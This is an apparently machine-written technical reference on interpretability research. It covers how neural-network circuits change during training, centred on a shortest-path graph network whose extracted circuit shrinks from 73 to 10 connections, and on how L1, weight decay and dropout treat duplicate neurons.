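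Many studies use only some of the available checkpoints. The comparison of neuron sets in pythia-1b covers six checkpoints, the last two of which are 93,000 steps apart. A change between those two could have happened suddenly or gradually over two-thirds of the training run.

A pass/fail threshold can make a gradual change look sudden. In the table above, the output of the route through A rises from 1.65 to 2.40 to 2.91, but the result changes from "fails" to "passes" between epochs 200 and 300. Reporting the score as well as the result avoids this problem. To narrow the gaps between checkpoints, researchers who train their own networks can repeat the run from the same random seed and save more checkpoints around the change.

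### Change against noise

Circuits extracted from the same checkpoint can differ, so a difference between checkpoints is evidence of change only if it is larger than the variation within each one. To measure that variation, researchers can repeat the extraction on resampled inputs and average the overlap between pairs of circuits. Suppose the average is 0.60 at both step 10,000 and step 20,000. An overlap of 0.58 between circuits from the two steps would then be no evidence of change, while an overlap of 0.20 would be strong evidence.

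The baseline depends on how researchers draw the samples. Méloux and colleagues got their mean overlap of 0.561 by resampling one dataset. With new datasets from the same source, the mean was 0.790. If two checkpoints had an overlap of 0.65, the circuit would look stable compared with the first mean but changed compared with the second.

Even random circuits overlap, and larger ones overlap more. Two random circuits that each contain half of a network's connections have a Jaccard overlap of about 1/3. If each contains 1 per cent, the overlap is about 0.005. For one model and one task, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares extracted circuits with random ones of the same size. On a score where lower means more stable, the extracted circuits got 0.27 and the random ones 0.42, so the extraction picked up more than chance.

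Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in Pythia models generally become more similar to the final circuit during training, though the similarity fluctuates throughout. They used between 70 and 200 examples per task, so some of the fluctuation could be noise from the extraction.

### Measuring how freely a head's weights can vary

Researchers can also follow parts of a network through training without extracting circuits. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures how freely the weights of one attention head can vary before the loss rises.

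The basic version of their measure covers all the weights. Take every setting near the current one whose loss is within ε of the current loss, and let *V*(ε) be the volume that these settings fill. The local learning coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens:

λ = −log₂ [*V*(ε/2) / *V*(ε)], as ε approaches zero

If the loss is *w*², the acceptable values of *w* run from −√ε to √ε. Halving ε divides this range by √2, so λ = 1/2. With two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the acceptable region is a disc whose area halves when ε does, so λ = 1. The four-connection network also has two adjustable weights, but its loss depends only on *a* + *b*. A fall in *b* can offset a rise in *a*, so the acceptable region is a strip that narrows in only one direction, and λ = 1/2. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary a lot with little effect on the loss,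 which Wang and colleagues interpret as low complexity.

Researchers calculate the refined coefficient for one head by varying only that head's weights. They can also refine it by choosing the data, for example by measuring the loss only on computer code. They can't calculate the volume directly in a transformer, so they take noisy training steps from the checkpoint, with an added term that pulls the weights back towards it, and record the average rise in loss.

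Wang and colleagues applied this to small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no blocks of neurons. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions, such as attending to the previous token or continuing repeated sequences. In the second layer, heads with high coefficients tended to have memorised more of the common token sequences, while those with low coefficients followed simple rules such as matching brackets. Two heads that continue repeated sequences had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When the researchers ablated that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

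The theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. The true coefficients of a transformer are also unknown, so Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

The coefficient measures only the harm done by moving a parameter away from its current value, so even an exact coefficient would not show whether a circuit is sufficient. In the table above, the coefficient for *a*, with *b* held fixed, is 1/2 at every epoch, although the route through A fails at first and later passes. The coefficient for *b* is also 1/2 at every epoch, including epoch 400, when neuron B contributes nothing, because moving *b* away from zero would still do harm.

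### Matching features across checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) follow features instead of heads. They use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for many checkpoints at once. With a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they would have to work out which features correspond.

For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations of the same layer at 32 checkpoints and combines them into a single list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Each checkpoint has its own vector **d** for each feature, and the crosscoder reconstructs that checkpoint's activations as:

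constant + *f*₁·**d**₁ + *f*₂·**d**₂ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with each feature's strength times the length of its vector. If a feature is absent at some checkpoint, a long vector there would add both error and penalty, so training shrinks it almost to zero. The vector's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and its direction shows whether the network still represents the feature the same way.

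In Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random initial weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. In the smaller model, feature directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those after it, and they turned more slowly from then on. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features.

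A feature can appear at a different point in training from the mechanism behind it. In Pythia-6.9B, the crosscoder features that help continue repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found that in most Pythia models the attention heads that continue such sequences emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. The crosscoder features come from a single middle layer and are classified by what activates them, while Tigges and colleagues score the behaviour of heads throughout the circuit.

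The presence of a feature also doesn't show that the network uses it, or which connections compute it. To test whether the network uses the features, Ge and colleagues ranked them by their estimated effect on tasks such as subject-verb agreement, then removed either the top features or all the others. These ablations act on one layer while the rest of the network keeps running, so they can't identify a set of connections that would do the task alone. The feature strengths are also computed from all 32 checkpoints at once, so a reconstruction of an early checkpoint may contain information that the network learned only later.

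## A shortest-path network whose circuit shrank from 73 connections to 10

Researchers rarely know what the correct circuit in a language model looks like, so they can't tell how close an extracted circuit is to it. To avoid this problem, He and colleagues chose a task with a well-known algorithm. They trained a small network on the task, extracted circuits at several checkpoints, and compared the final circuit with the algorithm neuron by neuron.

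### The Bellman–Ford algorithm

The task is to find the shortest distance from one point of a graph, the source, to the other points. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, starts with an estimate of 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. At each step it updates the estimate at every point *v*:

new estimate at *v* = smallest value of (estimate at *u* + length of the link from *u* to *v*)

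Here *u* runs over *v* and its neighbours. The link from a point to itself, called a self-loop, has length 0, so a point keeps its old estimate if no neighbour gives a better one.

Take a source S and two other points, A and B. The link from S to A has length 2, the link from S to B has length 7, and the link from A to B has length 3. With 1,000 as the large number, the estimates change as follows:

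| | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In step 1, the best total for B is 0 + 7 = 7, directly from S. In step 2, A has an estimate of 2, so the route through A gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is less than 7. After *k* steps, each estimate is the length of the shortest path that uses at most *k* links.

### A network built around the algorithm

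He and colleagues copied the network and most of the training set-up from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The network has two layers, one for each step of the algorithm. In each layer, a small aggregation network receives a neighbouring point's numbers and the length of the link to that neighbour. It does this for every neighbour and for the point itself, and the layer keeps the smallest results. A small update network then combines these with the point's previous numbers to produce its new ones.

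The architecture already takes the minimum, so training mainly has to find weights that add a neighbour's distance estimate to the length of the link. Five connections per layer are enough. Two bring these values to a single neuron, which adds them. A third carries the sum to the output of the aggregation network, and the last two carry the minimum through the update network. None of these values is negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.

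The five weights can take many values. The first layer could halve every distance, for instance, as long as the second layer doubles them before adding the link lengths. In the example above, A and B would then hold 1 and 3.5 after the first layer, and the second layer would still calculate 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 for B. The network that Nerem and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty came close to this kind of solution, with a second layer that cancels the scaling in the first.

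The network is far larger than the task requires. Each aggregation and update network has a hidden layer of 64 neurons, and every point holds eight numbers between the two layers. The connections add up to 18,240:

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation network | 2 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,224 | 9 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,672 |
| Update network | 65 × 64 + 64 × 8 = 4,672 | 72 × 64 + 64 × 1 = 4,672 |

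This number is the same for graphs of any size.

### Training and testing

The training set contains only a few graphs, mostly chains, and none has more than six points. In some graphs, the estimates already reflect one or two steps of the algorithm, so the network also trains on examples from the middle of a calculation. The test set contains 300 graphs with random link lengths, including small cycles, trees, random graphs and complete graphs (in which every point has a link to every other). The largest have 200 points, so a network that does well on the test set can handle graphs much larger than any it was trained on.

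He and colleagues trained the network for 20,000 epochs using the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. Each epoch made one weight update based on all the training graphs. The loss was the squared error plus an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. AdamW applied weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01.

For testing, they used relative errors:

test loss = average over graphs of the sum of |1 − true distance / predicted distance|

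For each graph, the loss adds up the errors at all points within two links of the source. A prediction of 9.9 for a true distance of 10 adds about 0.01, so a loss of 0.05 is very small for a graph with a hundred points. The fully trained network had a test loss of 0.0578.

### From 73 connections to 10

The network performed well on the test graphs by about epoch 1,000, almost as soon as its training loss had levelled off. Fresh extraction gave these circuits:

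| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Share of all connections | Test loss of the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.40% | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.17% | 0.0565 |
| 20,000 (final) | 10 | 0.05% | 0.0545 |

The final circuit had appeared by epoch 3,000, which matches the epoch found by backward tracing. The L1 term in the training loss also stabilised at about that point. So for about 2,000 epochs, the network could solve the task while its circuit was still shrinking.

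The final circuit is sufficient, and its loss is slightly lower than the full network's, so the other 18,230 connections add a little error. It is also necessary, because removing it raises the test loss to about 21,871. The loss is this high partly because the formula divides by the predicted distance. A prediction of 0.01 for a true distance of 5 adds 499 to the loss, while any prediction that is too high adds less than 1. The network fails without the circuit, but the loss is a poor measure of how far its predictions are from the true distances.

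The count of ten matches the minimum number of non-zero weights that Nerem and colleagues had calculated for this task and architecture. EAP, EAP-IG and a simple ranking by weight all led to a ten-connection circuit, while ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight needed 12 connections. Ranking by weight probably worked because few other large weights were left by the end of training.

The counts of 73 and 31 are less certain, because the search could have missed smaller circuits at those checkpoints. He and colleagues also built the pairs of clean and corrupted inputs from the test graphs, so the search and the test used the same graphs. The three counts are still comparable, because the circuits have similar losses. Backward tracing provides separate evidence of a change, because it requires no search at epoch 1,000. It shows that the ten final connections could not yet do the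 task alone, although ten others might have been able to.

He and colleagues draw a practical lesson for model compression, in which engineers derive a small network from a large one. Someone who watched only the test loss might have stopped training at epoch 1,000, when the smallest circuit extracted was seven times the size of the final one. Training for longer would have made the network easier to compress.

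### Computing a minimum without self-loops

In an earlier version of the experiment, the graphs had no self-loops. Each layer's minimum then covered only the neighbours, and the update network had to compare the result with the point's own estimate. Let *a* be the best total from the neighbours and *b* the point's own estimate. A network of ReLU neurons can find the smaller of the two with this formula:

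min(*a*, *b*) = *a* − ReLU(*a* − *b*)

If *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 3. If *a* = 7 and *b* = 5, the ReLU gives 2 and the result is 5.

He and colleagues found this calculation in the weights of the trained network. One hidden neuron in the first update network receives 0.4921*a* and passes on the neighbours' best total. Another computes the correction:

ReLU(0.5905*a* − 0.6102*b*)

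The next connection multiplies this by 0.9620, and the second layer can then rescale the correction and subtract it. The weights on *a* and *b* aren't quite equal, so the comparison is approximate.

The correction matters most at the source. In the three-point example, the totals from S's neighbours in step 1 are 1,000 + 2 and 1,000 + 7, while S's own estimate is 0. The formula gives 1,002 − ReLU(1,002 − 0) = 0, the correct value. Without the correction, S's estimate would become 1,002, and step 2 would use it to calculate the routes from S to A and B.

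This network also performed well early in training, but its circuit took much longer to reach its final form. The circuit extracted at epoch 10,000 had 20 connections. The final one had 17, with a test loss of 0.0599, compared with 0.0642 for the full network. The final circuit did not perform well alone until around epoch 18,000.

The connections that training later removed ran into and out of one hidden neuron in the first update network. At epoch 10,000, that neuron and another still shared the task of comparing *a* with *b*, much as A and B share a task in the four-connection network at the beginning of this reference.

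Even a small contribution from the extra neuron could explain why the final circuit began to work on its own so late. Suppose the neuron supplied 10 per cent of the correction. Without it, the source would hold about 100 after the first step instead of 0, an error far larger than the distances to A and B, which are 2 and 5. A fresh extraction would then find a circuit only slightly larger than the final one, even though the final connections would fail badly when run alone.

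No theorem shows that 17 connections are the minimum for the version without self-loops, because the calculation by Nerem and colleagues assumes that each point counts as its own neighbour. A longer run might also have removed more connections, since training ended only about 2,000 epochs after the final circuit began to work alone.

### Repeats from other starting weights

He and colleagues repeated the main experiment from four other sets of random starting weights. All four runs ended with circuits that do the same calculation, but with different neurons. They report the same general behaviour, in which the network performs well before its final circuit does. The counts of 73 and 31 come from the main run alone.

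Separate runs unsurprisingly used different neurons for the circuit, since the 64 neurons in a hidden layer differ only in their random weights before training. A ten-connection circuit passes through one of 64 neurons at six places and one of eight at another, so it has about 550 billion possible positions. The Jaccard overlap between two runs would probably be close to zero even though both networks use the same method. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints within one run, but to compare separate runs, researchers have to look at what the neurons compute.

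### A second task for one more connection

He and colleagues also trained a network to calculate distances and, at the same time, to tell whether each point can be reached from the source in two steps. For the second task, the network received a separate input marking the source, which would have allowed it to trace reachability without using distances. The extracted circuit instead has 11 connections and is almost identical to the shortest-path circuit. It calculates reachability from the distance:

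reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal value for the distance

A positive score means the point is reachable. An unreachable point keeps an estimate of around 1,000, so its score is far below zero. The full network classified every test point correctly, and the circuit alone got 98.3 per cent right. But the score turns negative once the internal value exceeds about 9, so a reachable point with a long enough link to the source would be classified as unreachable. He and colleagues found this flaw by reading the circuit's weights, as it did not show up in the 300 test graphs.

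Reusing the distance this way requires only one extra connection, while a separate circuit for reachability would probably have needed more. An L1 penalty favors the solution with fewer connections, but He and colleagues do not report training this network without the penalty, so the network may have learned the same shortcut without it.

### Refining a circuit or removing a rival

The circuit shrank, He and colleagues argue, because the network had a working but wasteful circuit from the start and the penalty made it more concise. Alternatively, the penalty could have gradually removed a rival mechanism, such as a memorised table of training answers. Researchers have found leftover circuits of this sort in other networks.

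The network did well on the test graphs almost as soon as it had fitted the training graphs. In grokking, by contrast, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Here the delay was in the final circuit's performance, not the network's. The circuit with 73 connections also handled graphs of up to 200 points, which a memorised table for graphs of at most six points could not have done.

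He and colleagues write that the extra connections in the main network were a necessary part of the early circuit. The ten final connections failed on their own at epoch 1,000, so at least some of the others were needed, but the path-by-path search could have included some that contributed nothing. The version without self-loops gives more direct evidence, because there He and colleagues identified what the removed connections did.

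The early circuit may also have contained two or more partial copies of the same calculation, one of which eventually replaced the others. Whether to call that refinement or the removal of duplicates is largely a matter of wording, but one could test for the copies by running the early circuit without the connections that survived to the end. If the other connections still produced roughly correct distances, up to a scaling factor, they would be duplicates. He et al. don't report such a test.

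### Whether the penalty caused the shrinkage

He and colleagues used both the L1 penalty and weight decay in every shortest-path run they report, and they extracted no circuits from a run without L1. They also trained a larger network on seven graph tasks, raising the L1 coefficient from zero to 0.001 during training and lowering weight decay from 0.1 to zero. Circuits from this network's checkpoints might have helped separate the effects of L1 and weight decay, but the researchers report circuits only for the finished network.

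The training settings make weight decay an unlikely cause. It multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.99999, at each update, which would shrink a weight by only about 2 per cent between epochs 1,000 and 3,000. The L1 penalty can act much faster, because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. A weight subject only to the L1 penalty eventually moves towards zero by about 0.001 per epoch, so a weight of 0.1 could disappear in roughly 100 epochs.

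However, the penalty alone can't explain when the final circuit appears. The versions with and without self-loops used the same L1 coefficient, but one final circuit began to work alone at about epoch 3,000 and the other at about epoch 18,000. The task and how the neurons divide the computation must also matter. The squared error on the training graphs also changed the weights throughout, and without a comparison run we can't tell how much of the shrinkage it would have caused by itself.

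Theory provides some independent support for the penalty's role. Nerem and colleagues proved that a network of this type must carry out the Bellman–Ford algorithm if its loss, including a penalty on the number of non-zero weights, comes close enough to the minimum on a suitable training set. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a form of L1 penalty that treats layers differently. Both results describe networks that have already reached a low loss, so they don't predict the order in which connections disappear. Wittig and colleagues also note that they cannot guarantee standard training will reach weights that work on new graphs.

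## How weight penalties affect several neurons that carry one feature

He and colleagues attribute the shrinking of their shortest-path circuit to the L1 penalty. *Building Effective Deep Neural Network Architectures One Feature at a Time* (Mundt, Konda and colleagues, 2017) makes the broader claim that large image-recognition networks typically rely on pruning and on regularisation (additions to training that discourage needlessly complex solutions) to become less redundant. This is right for the L1 penalty, with a few exceptions. But weight decay usually adds no penalty for duplicate neurons, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages them.

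### The cost of copying a neuron

A ReLU neuron with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 adds 3 to the output when *x* = 3. Four copies, each with an input weight of 1/2 and an output weight of 1/2, add the same total. Each copy has an activation of 1.5 and contributes 0.75. The four copies match the original neuron for every *x*, because halving the input to a ReLU halves its output.

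The output is the same, but the penalties differ. The table includes the L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for every non-zero weight, whatever its size.

| Penalty | One neuron | Four copies | *n* copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of absolute values) | 2 | 4 | 2√*n* |
| L2 (sum of squares) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L0 (number of non-zero weights) | 2 | 8 | 2*n* |

Each of *n* copies supplies 1/*n* of the output and has two weights of 1/√*n*. The L1 penalty is therefore 2*n* × 1/√*n* = 2√*n*, while the L2 penalty is 2*n* × 1/*n* = 2.

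Other weights could produce the same output, but none would have a lower L1 or L2 penalty. If a neuron's two weights must multiply to *s*, both penalties are lowest when each weight is √*s*. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, describe the general version for weight decay, called the neural balance theorem. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the squares of each ReLU neuron's input weights add up to the same total as the squares of its output weights.

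### Why L1 drives unequal copies apart

Duplicate neurons in a trained network rarely contribute equally to the output. Suppose one copy supplies a share *p* of the output and the other supplies 1 − *p*. The lowest L1 penalty is then 2(√*p* + √(1 − *p*)), and the lowest L2 penalty is 2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2.

| Shares | L1 cost | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.53 | 2 |
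| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 cost falls all the way from equal shares to a single neuron, so training can remove the second copy gradually. To see how, let both weights of a copy equal *s*, so that it supplies *s*² of an output that should be 1. Let *e* be the amount by which the total output falls short. Gradient descent on the squared error raises each weight in proportion to *e*·*s*, because a weight has more effect on the output if the weight it multiplies is large. The L1 penalty lowers every weight by the same amount, λ. Apart from the step size, each weight therefore changes by:

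*e*·*s* − λ

For example, if two copies have *s* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, they supply 0.64 and 0.36 of the output. With λ = 0.01, the penalty makes the total output settle about 0.014 below 1. The weights of the larger copy then change by 0.014 × 0.8 − 0.01 = +0.0012, and those of the smaller one by 0.014 × 0.6 − 0.01 = −0.0016. The larger copy therefore grows while the smaller one shrinks to zero.

Weight decay lowers each weight in proportion to its size, so the change is *e*·*s* − λ·*s*. The shortfall settles at *e* = λ, where both changes are zero and the copies stay at 0.8 and 0.6. This assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW, the optimizer in the shortest-path experiments, rescales the steps, so the copies would change at different rates.

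### Exceptions

Two copies that are exactly equal receive equal gradients and stay equal, even under L1, but any small difference between copies grows. According to *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020), neurons with identical input weights can diverge if their output weights differ, which gives them different gradients, or if dropout switches one off while the other continues to change. Exact ties are rare because most networks start from random weights.

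A more important exception is a penalty that covers only the output weights. In the four-connection network from the beginning, both input weights stay at 1 and the two output weights, *a* and *b*, add up to 1. The L1 penalty is then 1 for any split without negative weights, so L1 no longer favors a single neuron. The L2 penalty, *a*² + *b*², is 1 if one neuron carries the whole feature, 0.505 at the trained values of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.5 when the shares are equal. Weight decay would therefore pull the two neurons towards equal shares.

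Something similar can happen when the activation function doesn't scale as ReLU does. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function whose response changes shape when its input shrinks. A copy then has to keep roughly the original input weight *w*, and only the output weight *v* can be divided. The L2 cost of *n* copies is:

*n*·*w*² + *v*²/*n*

If a neuron has input weight *w* = 1 and output weight *v* = 4, its penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 17. Replacing it with four copies that each have the same input weight and a quarter of the output weight lowers the total penalty to 8. With *w* = *v* = 1, the same split raises the penalty from 2 to 4.25. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* lists weight decay as a possible reason for GPT-2's many duplicate neurons. By this arithmetic, weight decay could explain the duplicates of neurons with large output weights, but not the rest.

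### Features that line up with single neurons

The L1 penalty also affects how a network distributes several features over several neurons. Suppose one layer passes two features to the next through two neurons without ReLUs. The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1 to write the feature and another weight of 1 to read it.

Alternatively, the first feature could add 0.8 times its value to the first neuron and 0.6 times its value to the second, while the second feature adds −0.6 and 0.8 times its value to the same two neurons. The next layer can recover the first feature exactly by multiplying the neurons by 0.8 and 0.6 and adding the results, because the second feature's contributions cancel. It can recover the second feature in the same way, using −0.6 and 0.8.

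The L2 penalty, summed over the weights that write the features and those that read them, is 4 in either arrangement, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The L1 penalty is 4 if each feature has its own neuron and 5.6 if the features are mixed. An L1 penalty thus favors giving each feature its own neuron, which makes a circuit easier to extract because fewer connections carry each feature. A shortage of neurons can counteract this effect by forcing features to share neurons.

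### What a network with ten weights must compute

For the shortest-path task, Nerem and colleagues proved both how few weights are enough and what a network with so few weights must compute. Let *K* be the number of Bellman–Ford steps to learn, *L* the number of layers in the network (at least *K*), and *m* the number of layers inside each aggregation and update network. The smallest possible number of non-zero parameters is:

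*mL* + *mK* + *K*

The network in the previous section has *m* = *L* = *K* = 2, which gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The term *mL* covers the update networks, which need one weight per layer. The other two terms cover *K* aggregation networks, which each need one weight per layer plus one more, because each takes both a distance estimate and the length of a link as input.

The theorem uses a training loss that adds a charge of η for every non-zero parameter to the average absolute error. Let *M* be the number of points with a known distance in all the training graphs together, and let ε be the difference between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss. The training set must include certain small graphs, mostly chains of *K* + 1 links. If

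ε < η < 1 / (2*M*(*mL* + *mK* + *K*))

then every distance that the network predicts, on a graph of any size, lies between 1 − *M*ε and 1 + *M*ε times the correct value. If *M* = 50, for example, η must be below 0.001 in the two-layer network. A loss within 0.0001 of the minimum then guarantees errors of at most 0.5 per cent.

The proof begins with a network that carries out Bellman–Ford exactly using ten weights, so its loss is 10η. It then shows that fewer weights can't do this. One training graph has a single link of length 1, and the correct answers for its two points are 0 and 1. If every weight in a layer of an update network were zero, no information about the input could pass through that layer, and both points would get the same answer. Another graph can be solved only if *K* aggregation networks use both distances and link lengths.

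The two inequalities rule out every other number of weights. The upper limit on η keeps the whole penalty below 1/(2*M*), which is what an error of one half at a single point adds to the average. Leaving out a necessary weight would cost more in errors than it saved. And because ε is smaller than η, a network that close to the minimum can't afford an eleventh weight. With exactly ten, the calculation reduces to *K* updates of the form:

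new estimate at *v* = μ × smallest value of (estimate at *u* + ν × length of the link from *u* to *v*)

The training chains have links of different lengths in different places, and the error can be low on all of them only if each μ and ν is close to values that reproduce Bellman–Ford.

A simpler theorem by Nerem et al. needs no penalty, but it covers only a one-layer network with five parameters and eight training graphs, four of which are single links of lengths 2, 4, 6 and 8. The far point starts with a very large number as its estimate. If the output depended on that number for two of the lengths, the network would give both the same answer, so this can happen for at most one length. For the same reason, the ReLU can output zero for at most one other length. That leaves at least two lengths whose outputs lie on one straight line, which is enough to fix its slope near 1 and its intercept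 near 0. The small number of neurons constrains this network as the L0 penalty constrains the wide one.

### L0 in the theorem, L1 in practice

Gradient descent can't minimise an L0 penalty directly, because the penalty counts non-zero weights and a slight change to one of them leaves the count unchanged. Nerem and colleagues therefore trained with an L1 penalty, then checked that the trained network met the theorem's condition.

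That check is necessary because the two penalties can favor different solutions. Suppose the correct output always equals 5*u* and also *v* + *w*, where *u*, *v* and *w* are inputs. The network can then use either one weight of 5 or two weights of 1. L0 favors the single weight, while L1 favors the two smaller ones. L1 also shrinks the weights that the task requires. With λ = 0.01, a single neuron that should output 1 would settle at about 0.99.

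The substitute worked well in the shortest-path network. Nerem and colleagues trained one network with the L1 term and one without it. On 200 test graphs, including complete graphs with up to 200 points, the final test loss was 0.006 with L1 and 0.288 without. They also tested both networks on random graphs with about five links per point. To calculate six steps of Bellman–Ford, they ran the two-step network three times, feeding its output back in as input.

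| Points in the graph | With L1, two steps | With L1, six steps | No L1, two steps | No L1, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 |

Over two steps, larger graphs had little effect on either network's error. Over six steps, the network trained without L1 had three to five times its two-step error, while the error of the network trained with L1 stayed below 0.005. The network trained without L1 had learned a good approximation to Bellman–Ford, but its errors built up as the steps were repeated.

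He and colleagues extracted no circuits from a shortest-path run without L1, and this comparison partly fills that gap. It shows that the penalty affects the finished network, but Nerem and colleagues did not extract circuits from checkpoints, so it doesn't show when the extra connections disappear.

### Weight decay aligns neurons

Parhi and Nowak write that weight decay leads to sparse networks, in which many neurons have weights of exactly zero. This seems to contradict the table at the start, where copies cost nothing extra under L2. The balance theorem explains how both can be true. It implies that the lowest L2 cost of a neuron is:

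2 × (length of its input weights) × (length of its output weights)

Here the length of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because the formula doesn't square the lengths, the total behaves like an L1 penalty on whole neurons, and such penalties tend to set some neurons to zero. But four copies that each supply a quarter of the output still have the same total cost as one neuron. Weight decay penalises neurons that point in different directions when one direction would be enough. (A neuron's direction is given by the proportions between its input weights.)

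Suppose that two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are never negative and that the network should output their sum. It could do this in three ways, with these lowest costs:

| Design | L1 cost | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reads *x*₁ and B reads *x*₂ | 4 | 4 |
| A and B both read *x*₁ + *x*₂, and each supplies half the output | 4 | 2.83 |
| A alone reads *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Weight decay favors the second design over the first, so it can increase redundancy by turning two neurons with different features into two with the same feature. It does not favor the third design over the second, but L1 does.

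Research on the best possible solutions is consistent with this. According to Parhi and Nowak, networks with one input can always reach the minimum with fewer neurons than there are training examples, if the network also has a direct linear connection from input to output. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the solutions are generally not unique and include networks with arbitrarily many active neurons. That paper discusses the "L1 path norm", the sum of the products of input and output weights. For a network with one input, this norm corresponds to weight decay, not to an L1 penalty on individual weights.

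*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites an experiment in which many iterations of training with weight decay removed whole neurons. Ordinary training may take a long time to remove them. *PathProx* (2022) presents an algorithm that minimises the same objective faster by working directly with the product formula.

Researchers call the alignment of neurons condensation. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes it in small networks, image classifiers and transformers. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, it is clear in the last convolutional layer and much less so in the first. Condensation is especially common when training starts from very small weights. Engineers can merge aligned ReLU neurons into one without changing the output by adding their output weights, after adjusting for differences in the scale of their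 input weights.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, tested whether weight decay makes neurons condense when the starting weights are large. They trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons on four data points for 80,000 epochs. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons still pointed in many directions. Their contributions shrank until about epoch 16,000, and the neurons gathered into tight groups only after that. Without weight decay, a network with equally large starting weights also fitted the data quickly, but its neurons did not condense.

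Weight decay can't turn a neuron directly, because it shrinks all the input weights in the same proportion. It works through the small error that it keeps in the output. In simplified form, the remaining error is this fraction of the target:

λ / (*r* + λ)

Here *r* measures how strongly the output responds to a training step. With λ = 0.001, the fraction is about 0.1 per cent when *r* = 1 and 1 per cent when *r* = 0.1. As the weights shrink, *r* falls and the error grows. The error turns each active neuron towards one of a limited number of directions in which the neuron can most reduce the error nearby. Neurons that no training example activates shrink without turning, and with this experiment's settings their contribution would fall to about a ten-millionth of its starting value.

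The neurons don't always form the simplest solution. In runs with other target functions, Xu, Lin and colleagues found more groups than the target required. They also trained a small transformer twice from the same starting weights on a task that combines additions and subtractions, once without weight decay and once with a coefficient of 0.8. The weights that attention heads use to score positions aligned only in the run with weight decay, which also did much better on combinations absent from the training data. That coefficient is far higher than the 0.01 used in the shortest-path experiments, so weaker decay might have had less effect.

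Condensation can make a circuit's connection count overstate the complexity of its calculation. Suppose 40 aligned neurons each supply 2.5 per cent of an output. A circuit that must come within 5 per cent of the full network's output needs at least 38 of them, although one merged neuron could replace them. Under weight decay, a network's calculation can therefore become simpler while the extracted circuit stays large.

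### Dropout rewards copies

During training, dropout randomly switches off some neurons and scales up the outputs of the rest to compensate. Suppose the correct output is 3, and each neuron stays on with probability 1/2 and doubles its output when on. A single neuron that supplies the whole output gives either 6 or 0, so the squared error is always 9. Two neurons that each supply half give 6, 3, 3 or 0 with equal probability, so the average squared error is 4.5. With *n* neurons sharing the output equally, the average is 9/*n*.

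Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, derive that dropout in the last hidden layer adds, on average, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of the neurons' contributions to the output. For two copies with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the sum is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². It is 0.5 when the shares are equal, 0.82 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when one copy is gone, so the dropout penalty increases across these three cases while the L1 penalty decreases.

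The same penalty makes neurons align, because parts of their contributions that cancel each other still add to the sum of squares. To test this, Zhang and Xu trained a network without dropout until its loss was low, then switched on either dropout or the penalty they had derived. Both led to condensation, but training on random batches of two examples, which also adds noise, did not. So the cause is the particular penalty that dropout creates rather than noise in general.

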